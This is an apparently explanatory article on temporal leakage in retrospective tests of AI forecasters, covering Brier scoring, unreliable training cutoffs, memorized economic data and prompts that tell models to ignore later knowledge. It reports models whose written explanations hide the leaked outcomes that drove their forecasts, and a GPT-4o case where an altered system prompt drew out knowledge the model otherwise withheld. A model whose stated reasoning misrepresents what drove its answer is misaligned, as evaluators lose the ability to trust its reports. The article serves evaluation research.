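# Temporal leakage and overfitting in retrospective tests of AI forecasters

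## What it means to test a forecaster on the past

An AI forecaster is a computer system that gives probabilities for future events, such as a 70% chance that a bill passes before June. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model's knowledge stops at some past date, so most forecasters also have a search tool that fetches recent news. Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events, ran 65 simple forecasters of its own in early 2026. Each received a question, the exact rules for settling it, a news summary and the day's date. Metaculus instructed the model to write down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer, then give a percentage. More elaborate systems run several searches at once and combine the forecasts of several models.

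Researchers can test how good such a system is in two ways. In a live test, they record its forecasts before the outcome exists and score them later. In a backtest, they take questions whose answers they already know and have the system predict them as if from an earlier date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call the live test the gold standard, and few people in the field would disagree. A backtest may suffer from temporal leakage, which means that information from after the earlier date reaches the system by any route. The score then partly measures memory or lookup.

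### One question on a timeline

On 17 April 2023 a frozen valve stopped SpaceX from launching its Starship rocket. The same day, Metaculus opened a question on whether Starship would lift off before 1 May. Starship lifted off on 20 April, so the answer became Yes ten days before the question was due to close. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this as its sample question. Suppose a researcher in early 2024 wants to backtest OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 on it.

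| Date | What happens | Term |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | The model's training data ends | Training cutoff |
| 17 April 2023 | Metaculus opens the question | |
| 18 April 2023 | The model predicts as if this were today; its search tool should return nothing later | As-of date |
| 20 April 2023 | Starship lifts off | Resolution date |
| 30 April 2023 | Planned closing date | |
| Early 2024 | The researcher runs the backtest | |

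The three dates have to come in this order for the test to be fair. GPT-4-1106-Preview, which Halawi and colleagues also used, had a training cutoff of April 2023. Its training data might have included reports of the launch, so the Starship question is useless for testing that model. A long gap between the training cutoff and the as-of date doesn't cause this problem, but the model then depends on its search tool for everything that happened in between.

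The researcher chooses the as-of dates, and a poor choice can hint at the answer. Halawi and colleagues used up to five per question, bunched towards the start. If a question is open for D days, the kth date falls (D − 1)^(k/5) days after opening. For Starship, D is 13, so the five dates fall about 1.6, 2.7, 4.4, 7.3 and 12 days after opening. Only the first two come before the launch, and the procedure drops the rest. Spacing all five between the opening and the resolution date would have hinted at the answer, because a question about whether something will happen by a deadline resolves early only if it happens, and the as-of dates would have been crowded into the first three days.

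### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Here are three forecasts of the Starship launch. The third is the earliest that Metaculus recorded for its users as a group.

| Probability of liftoff | Score, given that Starship flew | Score if it had stayed on the ground |
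|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.725 | 0.076 | 0.526 |

A single question is weak evidence of skill, since the forecaster who gave 0.2 may have had good reasons and bad luck. Researchers therefore average scores over hundreds of questions. If the true probability of an event is p, the expected score of a forecast f is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest when f equals p, so forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe.

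The second term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on the forecast. On questions with a 50% chance of either outcome, a perfect forecaster averages 0.25. On events with a 5% chance, a forecaster who knows only that probability averages 0.0475. A Brier score of 0.15 could therefore be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another, so scores from different benchmarks can't be compared.

A score needs a baseline on the same questions at the same dates, usually the crowd forecast. Metaculus computes this as a median that gives more weight to each person's later forecasts. On Manifold and Polymarket, where users bet on outcomes, it is the market price. The crowd is a demanding standard. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combined forecast of all users consistently beat that of the best 5, 10 or 30. But Paleka and colleagues stress that a forecaster that can find the crowd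 forecast can match it by copying, with no skill of its own. They prefer to measure how far a system improves on the crowd.

### Why researchers backtest anyway

Testing on past questions gives developers scores at once, while a live test has to wait for its questions to resolve. The questions that Halawi and colleagues collected took 42 days on average, and questions about slower matters take years. Developers also usually have more than one thing to test. The same team tuned its system in stages, choosing the best way to select articles before comparing 15 reasoning prompts, and each stage needed scores from the one before.

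Past events can also give a model forecasting practice that people can't get. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of asking how likely the Soviet Union's collapse looked from 1980. A model with no data after 1980 could train on that question, but people can't because they know how it ended.

Retrospective tests also need a supply of new questions. A past question is free of leakage for a given model only if the answer came after the model's training cutoff, and each new model tends to have a later cutoff than the last. The test questions of Zou and colleagues resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022. *AutoCast++* (2023), a follow-up on the same questions, left out newer language models because their training data might include the answers. Halawi and colleagues needed new questions, so they gathered 48,754 from five platforms,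 going back to 2015. They kept 5,516 after removing vague, personal and little-used questions, along with other types they did not need. Only 914 of those had opened after 1 June 2023, late enough to test their models. The training data of a model with a 2025 cutoff could include the answers to all 914.

This supply problem explains why laboratories run backtests, but it is also an argument for live tests, because an outcome that doesn't exist yet can't be in anyone's training data. A laboratory with a new model wants results without waiting for future events, so it tests on questions that have resolved since the model's training cutoff. The newest models, which people most want to know about, have the fewest such questions.

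### The backtests of 2022 to 2024

For their dataset, Autocast, Zou and colleagues took 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments and added more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by publication date, so that a model could see only what had appeared before its forecast. They called this method "retrodiction". An earlier experiment had tested GPT-3 on Metaculus questions without filtering them by date, so some of the answers would have been in its training data. Autocast was designed to rule this out, and it splits training and test questions at mid-2021. The best model got 65% of the true/false questions right, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the crowd. The comparison favored the crowd, because Zou and colleagues used its last forecast before each question closed, when the answer was often nearly clear.

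Two years later the gap looked much smaller. Halawi and colleagues built a system around GPT-4 that searched for news, summarised it, reasoned through the question several ways and combined the results. On their 914 test questions it scored 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd and 0.208 for GPT-4 without search. Where the crowd was unsure, with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the system did slightly better than the crowd, scoring 0.238 to 0.240. This was about half of all forecasts. The lead widened a little, to 0.240 against 0.247, on the 22% that were also made early and with at least five relevant articles. The paper claimed that the system "nears" the crowd, which fits these scores, although Paleka and colleagues later found that a small share of the questions gave away their own answers.

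In September 2024, Phan, Zeng and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (2024). They tested it on 177 Metaculus questions that had resolved after October 2023, the model's stated training cutoff, and allowed it only articles published before a set date. The bot was right 87.7% of the time (±1.4 points) and the crowd 87.0%, a difference of about one question. They called the bot superhuman because it matched the crowd, and crowds beat nearly every individual.

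In the discussion under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, readers soon asked how the team had dealt with contamination. One offered to bet that the bot would do worse than advertised on questions still open, and added that even the advertised performance would not make it superhuman. Accuracy was also a weak measure, because it counts a forecast of 51% and one of 99% as equally right. Paleka and colleagues would use it only as a sanity check. Their paper describes ways that backtests like this one can leak, including through unreliable date filters in search engines. They concede that they have no proof that these faults made anyone's true performance lower than claimed, but argue that nobody could tell whether they did.

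Live results from the same months favored human forecasters. In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus compared the combined forecast of the leading bots with that of a team of professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. The bots lost by 11.3 points per question on the site's scale, where zero means a draw. A simple GPT-4o bot came fourth among the bots, so GPT-4o was competitive for its time. The comparison with FiveThirtyNine is loose, since the questions differed and a team of Pros is not the ordinary Metaculus crowd. Still, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, compared the live results with the published claims of parity with top forecasters and did not treat the backtests behind those claims as conclusive.

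### Where live tests stand

The live results have since changed a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench collects forecasts of events that have not yet happened. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms ("market questions"), and software generates the others from data series such as stock prices and conflict counts ("dataset questions"). The benchmark compares models with a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that models did significantly worse than the superforecasters' median. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the superforecasters were still ahead, by a gap they called modest.

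This changed in July 2026 with the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute calculated a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI. This means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would put the system at least this far behind about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

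The comparison is weakest on the human side. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical extrapolation, which it says grows less reliable with time; it planned a new round for autumn 2026. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, while research shows that forecasting teams beat individuals. It also raises the concern that models copy market prices, since an earlier analysis by the institute found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for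 the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Parity between AI systems and superforecasters on market questions may therefore mean that both forecast close to the market price.

Metaculus has more recent human forecasts, and it hides them from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, reports that a team of ten Pros led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so the lead is no evidence of a real difference. The Pros had led by 1.25 points in spring, which could also be due to chance, and by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Only the best bots came this close to the Pros; a team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points. Individual Pros also took the top four places when people and bots were ranked together.

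"No significant difference" does not mean "no difference", as Metaculus itself warned in the spring. But it is hard to dispute that AI forecasters are catching up with the best humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who now works with an AI forecasting company, says he thinks language models are close to the best forecasters, though a year earlier he thought they could not compete. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

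None of this means that a particular backtest is sound. If a search tool returns an article published after the resolution date, the score improves however well or badly the system forecasts. Parity in 2026 also doesn't show that a GPT-4o bot had reached parity in 2024, when bots were well behind in live tests. People still run backtests. In July 2026, according to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* had an AI system predict the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls on what the model could already know, and the system matched the market. The credibility of that result depends on those controls, and a good ForecastBench score doesn't remove the need to check them. Metaculus tournament questions resolve within a few months, so testing how well an AI forecaster predicts events three years ahead requires either a backtest or a three-year wait.

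## Outcomes learned in training and unreliable cutoff dates

A language model's training data can reveal how a question turned out even if it never contains the question. Suppose the question is whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023, the as-of date is January 2023, and the model's training data runs to mid-2024. What happens to the economy in 2023 determines the answer and also shapes the news stories, company reports and forum posts from the following months that the model trains on. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes this as a common cause, because later events produce both the answer and the training text. Searching the training data for copies of the test question, a standard check on exam-style benchmarks, would not detect this leakage.

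Later knowledge can also affect how a model reads old documents. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about the housing market. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might label the article optimistic, while a model that has also trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis might label it negative. To check whether a task has this problem, the paper suggests asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. It usually wouldn't for copying a reported number out of a document, but it would for listing the risks mentioned in a 2007 earnings call, because knowing which risks came true affects what looks like a risk.

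### Remembered answers and partial evidence

Zhang and Stadie distinguish two kinds of leakage. In answer leakage, the model has memorized the outcome. In evidence leakage, it has learned later information that is only correlated with the outcome, and this shifts the probability it assigns.

The second kind is harder to notice but can improve a score nearly as much. Suppose an event happened, and a model with no leaked information would have given it a probability of 0.4, for a Brier score of 0.36. A model that has memorized the outcome gives a probability of 1 and scores 0. A model that has learned only some later hints might give 0.7 and score 0.09. That forecast is only halfway to the truth, but it gets three quarters of the possible improvement in score. This assumes that the hints point the right way, and a false rumor in the training data would make the forecast worse.

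Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked for leaked facts in models' explanations of their predictions. They gave three models questions with an as-of date and no search tool, and told them to respect the date. Their software split each explanation into single claims, looked up when each claim first became public, and weighted it by how much it moved the prediction. For Qwen3.5-35B, leaked claims carried 5.2% of the weight on 1,942 questions that had resolved before all three models' training cutoffs. The share was 0.6% on 827 questions that resolved after the cutoffs, and they attributed that 0.6% to invented claims that happened to carry later dates. For Claude Sonnet 4, the shares were 1.0% before the cutoffs and 0.2% after.

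The two sets of questions came from different benchmarks, so the dates may not explain the whole difference. The method also checks only what a model writes down. A model can raise its forecast from 0.4 to 0.7 without stating the fact that caused the change, so these percentages probably miss much of the evidence leakage.

### Recall of economic data

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o's memory directly by asking it for economic figures on particular dates from 1990 onward, such as the closing level of the S&P 500. They used the August 2024 version, which has a stated training cutoff of October 2023. In the basic test, they gave the model no other information.

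| Series | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |
| GDP growth, average error | 0.15 percentage points | 0.95 percentage points |
| Monthly change in US payrolls, average error | 0.00% (last ten years) | 97.4% |
| Whether the 10-year Treasury yield was above 4% | 98% correct | 29% correct |

The model recalled monthly payrolls with no error for ten years. Nobody could forecast them that accurately, so it must have memorized them. It recalled data from recent years better than data from the 1990s, and famous companies' share prices better than those of obscure companies, probably because more text mentions recent years and famous companies. It could also date the front-page headlines of *The Wall Street Journal* almost perfectly.

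Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can tell memory from skill on questions that resolved before the cutoff. A correct forecast might come from good reasoning or from recall. If the forecast is wrong, the model may have reasoned without using recall and failed, or it may have known the outcome and imitated what people believed at the time, as a helpful assistant might when told to ignore later events. Researchers want to know how the same model would have answered if its training had stopped at the as-of date, but any output it gives is compatible with every possible answer to that question.

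The argument is sound, but it applies to someone who has only the model's outputs and makes no further assumptions. It doesn't show that the model lacks skill. Zhang and Stadie prove a similar result for backtest scores and then get around it by using outside information, such as the scores of a comparable model with an earlier cutoff.

Many researchers report results on questions from before the training cutoff and add a few later questions as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object that such a check usually has too few questions to detect a fall in accuracy. With 40 later questions, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points, so a true fall from 70% to 60% would usually go unnoticed. They argue that if there are enough later questions to be informative, those should be the main test. Relying on later questions requires knowing when the training data ends.

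### What a stated cutoff covers

Developers publish a cutoff to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers don't intend it as a guarantee for forecasting tests, and some, including Mistral, publish no date. The date may cover only pretraining, in which the model learns from a large collection of text. Developers then train the model further on instructions and on people's ratings of its answers, and they may have collected some of this material after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues expect this further training to leak a small amount of information, while Lopez-Lira and colleagues say there is no evidence that it extends a model's knowledge.

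A system prompt, the set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation, can also contain facts from after the model's training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues cite a report on the system prompt in Anthropic's Claude app. The prompt included the fact that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. In a backtest run through the app, the prompt would have given the model the answer to any question about who was president on that date. Researchers can avoid this by calling the model directly with their own system prompt.

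Sources can disagree even about a model's stated cutoff date. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) lists the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as September 2024, while *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, lists it as August 2025. A test that relied on the earlier date could include a question that resolved in March 2025, but if the later date is correct, the model may have learned the outcome in training.

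A model's knowledge also doesn't stop at a single date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured which version each model predicted best, word by word. They call the date of that version the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For three models trained on the Pile dataset, it was March 2020, the month the dataset's makers copied Wikipedia. For RedPajamas, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, it was mid-2019, although the training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

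Cheng and colleagues traced the mismatch to two causes. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose recent editions contain many old pages. Their software for removing duplicates also misses copies that differ by a few spaces or citation numbers. As a result, more than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in the RedPajamas data were versions from before 2023. The makers of another dataset had excluded all pages from Wikipedia's own site, but Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia text in it that came from copies on other sites.

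*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports similar unevenness across facts. It tested two small open models on 18 facts that change regularly. Some answers were current up to the cutoff, while others were years out of date.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) estimates a model's training cutoff from its answers to questions about the news. The researchers had a language model generate candidate questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then selected by hand 1,713 whose answers nobody could easily have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. They ordered the answers by date and used a statistical method to find where a model's score suddenly dropped.

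| Model | Stated cutoff | Drops in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 and April 2022 |
| Grok-3 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |

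Models with two drops may have gone through a main round of training and a later update on less data. Asking the model for its cutoff is less reliable than any of these methods. For example, gpt-oss-120b's answer was September 2021, almost three years before the date OpenAI gives.

In Pęzik and colleagues' full list of tested models, which is much longer than this table, most of the mismatches are in the safe direction, with knowledge fading before the stated cutoff. But this table doesn't make it safe to start a backtest of gpt-oss-120b in October 2023, because a drop shows only where the model stops answering most questions correctly, and it may still have learned plenty about particular later events. RedPajamas, for example, has an effective cutoff of 2019 but was trained on a version of Wikipedia from 2023. The last three rows are more worrying, since those models seem to have some knowledge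 from after the stated date. The difference is seven months for GPT-3.5-turbo and only a month or two for the two Grok models, where it might be imprecision in the method.

### The Biden–Xi meeting

Paleka and colleagues give an example of possible knowledge beyond the cutoff, using the same version of GPT-4o that Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested. They asked the model when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. They then added a system prompt stating that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official one, and asked again. It correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November 2023 at a summit in San Francisco. The meeting was not public until 8 November.

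The model seems to have learned about the meeting and also learned to act as though its knowledge ended in October, but Paleka and colleagues say in a footnote that they can't confirm this. In October 2023 the press was already discussing a possible visit by Xi, so the model could have guessed the most likely date.

Two larger tests of this model fit the official cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found that its score dropped at the end of October 2023, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues found no sign of recall after that. Neither result rules out hidden knowledge. In the first test, GPT-4o declined to answer 99% of the questions about later events, and the altered system prompt seems to have overcome that kind of refusal. Lopez-Lira and colleagues stress that failing to draw out a memory with one prompt doesn't prove that the memory is absent. Asking about a list of unguessable events from November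 2023 under the altered prompt would give much better evidence than one summit.

### Stated cutoff, buffer or release date

Researchers commonly use one of three rules to decide which questions are late enough to include. The rules are shown here for the same version of GPT-4o, and the three-month buffer is only an example.

| Rule | Usable questions start | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff | October 2023 | Later training data, or a wrong date |
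| Stated cutoff plus three months | January 2024 | Material gathered shortly before release |
| Release date | August 2024 | Later changes to the model or its system prompt |

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses the first rule. It admits a question for a given model only if the question's as-of date is no earlier than the model's stated cutoff, which it calls an "operational proxy" because the true boundary is unknown. Zhang and Stadie require a buffer of at least 30 days between the cutoff and a question's resolution. Paleka and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months.

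These rules also differ in which date they compare with the cutoff. If a question resolves after the cutoff but has an as-of date before it, the training data can't contain the answer, but it can contain evidence from between the as-of date and the cutoff. *WorldReasoner* therefore compares the cutoff with the date on which a question begins. It warns that models with recent cutoffs can look artificially strong because their training data was still being written after many of the benchmark's questions had begun.

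The release date is the safest of the three, because a model can't have trained on events that happened after its developer finished it. Paleka and colleagues call it a strict upper bound, apart from changes to the system prompt, since most developers don't change a version after releasing it. Pęzik and colleagues are more cautious about models available only through the developer's servers, because outsiders can't check whether those models have changed.

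In *Backtesting with LLMs*, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, considers the risk that a developer might make small updates to fix bugs or improve conversations, using new training material that could mention recent events. The company writes, "In our tests, we have never seen this happen." It therefore backtests on events after the stated cutoff, and gives the November 2025 election for mayor of New York as an example for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This is encouraging, since the company depends on such tests for its work. But the post doesn't describe the tests, and asking a model who won an election would reveal a remembered answer much more easily than it would reveal a slight shift in the model's probabilities. The post also gives the model's cutoff as July 2025 in one place and June 2025 in another.

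The release-date rule is safer but excludes more questions, including ten months of them for GPT-4o. FutureSearch says that the models it would want to use generally have cutoffs within the past year, and that testing on older events would mean using an earlier generation of models, with a drastic loss of quality. A three-month buffer after the cutoff seems a reasonable compromise for choosing between prompts during development. It would have covered the late drops for both Grok models, but not for GPT-3.5-turbo. A claim to match human forecasters may rest on a difference of 0.01 in the Brier score, so it should be tested using the release date. The choice may matter less in future, because the gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking.

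### Effects on rankings

If leakage raised every model's score by the same amount, a backtest could still show which model is best. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether leakage raises all scores equally.

Douven asked 15 models for probabilities on 208 questions from Manifold, without a search tool. The questions resolved between June 2024 and March 2026, and the models' cutoffs ranged from March 2023 to August 2025. He ranked the models on these questions, then ranked them again on 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than every cutoff. Of these, 48 came from the original set and 46 were new. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.532, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

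*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the scores of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four ordinary benchmarks of school science, arithmetic, common sense and exam knowledge. A model should do worse on the paraphrases if it has memorized the wording of the questions rather than learned the skill. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation was 0.972 when newly written questions replaced the paraphrases.

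The method can detect distortion. When Xiao and Cheng switched to paraphrased questions, one of the models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions fell 17 places on the arithmetic benchmark. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when half the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 percentage points on half the questions. Among the public models, 95% of the measured advantages were below 3.5 points.

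The kind of test explains much of the disagreement. An ordinary benchmark stays the same for years, so nearly all current models have had a chance to see it. Xiao and Cheng tried to compare exposed and unexposed models in another collection of 12 models, but 9 of its 11 benchmarks had no unexposed model. Forecasting questions, by contrast, become exposed one at a time, as they resolve. In Douven's set, 156 of the 208 questions had resolved before Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff, and none before Mistral 7B's. The advantage was therefore unequal from the start, which is when Xiao and Cheng would expect a ranking to change.

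Paraphrasing wouldn't help with forecasting questions either, because a model that has memorized who won an election can answer however the question is worded. The method behind the 0.997 figure therefore can't detect the kind of leakage that matters most in a backtest.

But chance probably explains some of Douven's result too. He warns that 94 questions are too few for a stable ranking of individual models, while Xiao and Cheng had 3,691. All 15 models also scored worse on the clean questions than a forecaster who always answers 50%, so there was little skill to rank, and small chance differences could move a model several places. I would not draw any conclusion from LLaMA's rise to sixth.

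Douven's comparison between groups of models is more reliable because it averages over many models. On all 208 questions, the combined forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the combined forecast of the ten large commercial models. The gap was 8.9% on the clean questions and 13.4% on the 48 clean questions from the original set. Douven concludes that much of the large models' apparent advantage came from knowing outcomes. Their later cutoffs may also account for some of it, since they knew more about the period just before each question resolved.

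A fair ranking therefore needs questions late enough for every model in it. Filtering separately for each model, as *WorldReasoner* does, keeps more questions, but the models then answer different ones, and a model with an easier set will look better. Using only questions from after the latest cutoff avoids this, but adding a model to the comparison can shrink the set further. Douven had 48 of his original 208 questions left, and he recommends at least 200 to 300.

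## Making a trained model ignore what it knows

Testing several models only on questions that resolved after the latest of their training cutoffs, as Douven did, leaves few questions. Researchers would have thousands more if they could make a trained model ignore what it learned about events after an earlier date, and the easiest way to try is to tell the model to use only what people knew before that date.

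*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with 470 or 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments (the paper gives both totals). Of these, 201 resolved before April 2024, the earliest model cutoff, so every model could have learned the answers. The other 276 were supposed to have resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff. Each model forecast every question under four conditions: with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with and without writing out its reasoning first. Li and colleagues ran each condition three times and averaged the forecasts.

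If the instruction worked and the two groups were equally hard, a model would have about the same Brier score on both. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of this gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data contains so much about elections and wars. Written reasoning made little further difference.

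| With the instruction | Gap, forecast only | Gap, with written reasoning | Explanations with no later facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 | 98.8% |
| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 | 98.2% |

The reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, had larger gaps, even though almost none of their explanations mentioned anything from after January 2023. GPT-4o checked the explanations and agreed with human checkers on 94% of a sample of 36. An explanation that mentions no later information is therefore poor evidence that a forecast is free of leakage.

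The paper's individual examples are less convincing than its averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the accession. They did so in March 2023, so the explanation openly uses leaked information. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024, citing how rarely wars end within a year. That forecast was right, but a sensible person with no knowledge of 2023 might have made the same one.

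### Were the later questions harder?

To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared the forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question. The users scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. Li and colleagues contrasted this with a difference of 0.13 for the models. The 0.13 figure seems to come from the runs without the instruction, since the average gap in the table above is about 0.07, but 0.07 is still much more than 0.011.

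The human comparison doesn't account for how far ahead the models had to forecast. Metaculus users had current news when each question opened, while the models were instructed to forecast every question as if it were January 2023. A model that obeyed perfectly would be predicting the earlier questions at most 15 months ahead and the later ones about two years ahead or more. It would probably do worse on the later ones, so some gap could remain even if the model ignored everything it knew about later events.

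Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which could have learned the answers, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, with a stated cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. Question difficulty can't explain the gap, and on questions from after both cutoffs DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, at 0.23 against 0.21.

But DeepSeek's later cutoff also gave it more recent news. For a question that opened in November 2024, its training data could have included the outcome, but it could also have included October's news, which any forecaster in November would have had. Using either would break the instruction, but only using the outcome would be leakage in a backtest with a November as-of date. The comparison can't separate the two. Asking both models the questions at the same distance from resolution doesn't give them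 the same information, though Li and colleagues argue that it controls for recency.

Recency probably isn't the main explanation, though. GPT-5.1 did about as well on questions from one to three months after its cutoff as on later ones, so being close to the cutoff doesn't seem to have helped it much. Each model's score also worsened sharply around its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek, whereas an advantage from recent news should fade more gradually.

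The paper gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in its list of models but January 2025 in this comparison, and it doesn't report how many questions the comparison used. Questions from late 2024 should belong to neither of the two main groups, yet the groups' 201 and 276 questions add up to all 477. Some late-2024 questions may have ended up in the later group, since one of the paper's examples of a later question is about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025. The answers to those questions could have been in the training data of models with January 2025 cutoffs, which would make the measured gap too small.

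The 48% is therefore a rough figure, and Zhang and Stadie's proof that before-and-after scores can't isolate leakage applies to it too. The practical conclusion still seems safe, because the remaining gap of 0.07 is more than twice the 0.03 that separated Halawi and colleagues' system from the crowd. Leakage could distort a comparison that close even if it explained only part of the gap.

### Other tests of date instructions

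Most other studies check whether a model's answer contains a later fact, which is easier to measure than an effect on a probability. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, first confirmed that a model knew a share price or the date of an event, then asked for it as of an earlier date. They also asked for lists of facts and research papers from before a given date. These are GPT-4o's leakage rates:

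| Task | Told the date | Also told not to use later information |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a share price one year ahead | 86.6% | 7.2% |
| Date an unexpected event, from 7 days before | 67.3% | 38.0% |
| Date an unexpected event, from one year before | 12.1% | 3.5% |
| List notable computer science papers | 82.0% | 86.1% |

The instruction was less successful than it appears in the first row, because GPT-4o avoided the remembered price partly by giving implausible ones. The average distance between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from about $72 to $491. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on this task. Its leakage fell from 36.2% to 5.9%, while its distance from the analysts barely changed. But it still leaked 97.7% of the time on event dates seven days ahead.

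Newer models have the same problem. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found average leakage on event dates of 22% for GPT-5.4, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With an as-of date one day before the event, all three leaked between 44% and 50% of the time. The instruction "Use only information available before" a date worked better than "Assume today is" that date, and both worked better when placed before the question than after it. Ding and colleagues also trained a small model to criticize answers that contained later facts, which cut its leakage from 77% to under 1%. This training requires access to the model's weights. A model that has learned not to state an outcome may also still use it when choosing a probability.

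Studies disagree about whether reasoning helps a model ignore what it knows. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) includes questions such as when, as of 2018, the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer is 2020, because nobody could have foreseen the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. Three ordinary models changed their answers in 19% of such cases on average, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 71%. Yet Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success on a filtered set of these questions from 51% to 25%. Asking it first to restate the date limit and recall one relevant fact with its year raised success to 66%.

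The type of question may explain why reasoning models do well here and badly in Li and colleagues' experiment. A model can work out the 2018 answer from the Olympics' four-year cycle. Most forecasting questions can't be answered from such a rule, so being good at reconstructing what people expected may not help a model keep a known outcome from influencing its probability.

### Hiding names and dates

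Before asking a model for a prediction, researchers can also remove the details that would let it recognize the event. This is common in finance, where the model usually reads a document and predicts what will happen to a company. Software replaces each name, date and figure with a label, giving sentences such as "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees". Some researchers also have a language model reword the rest of the text.

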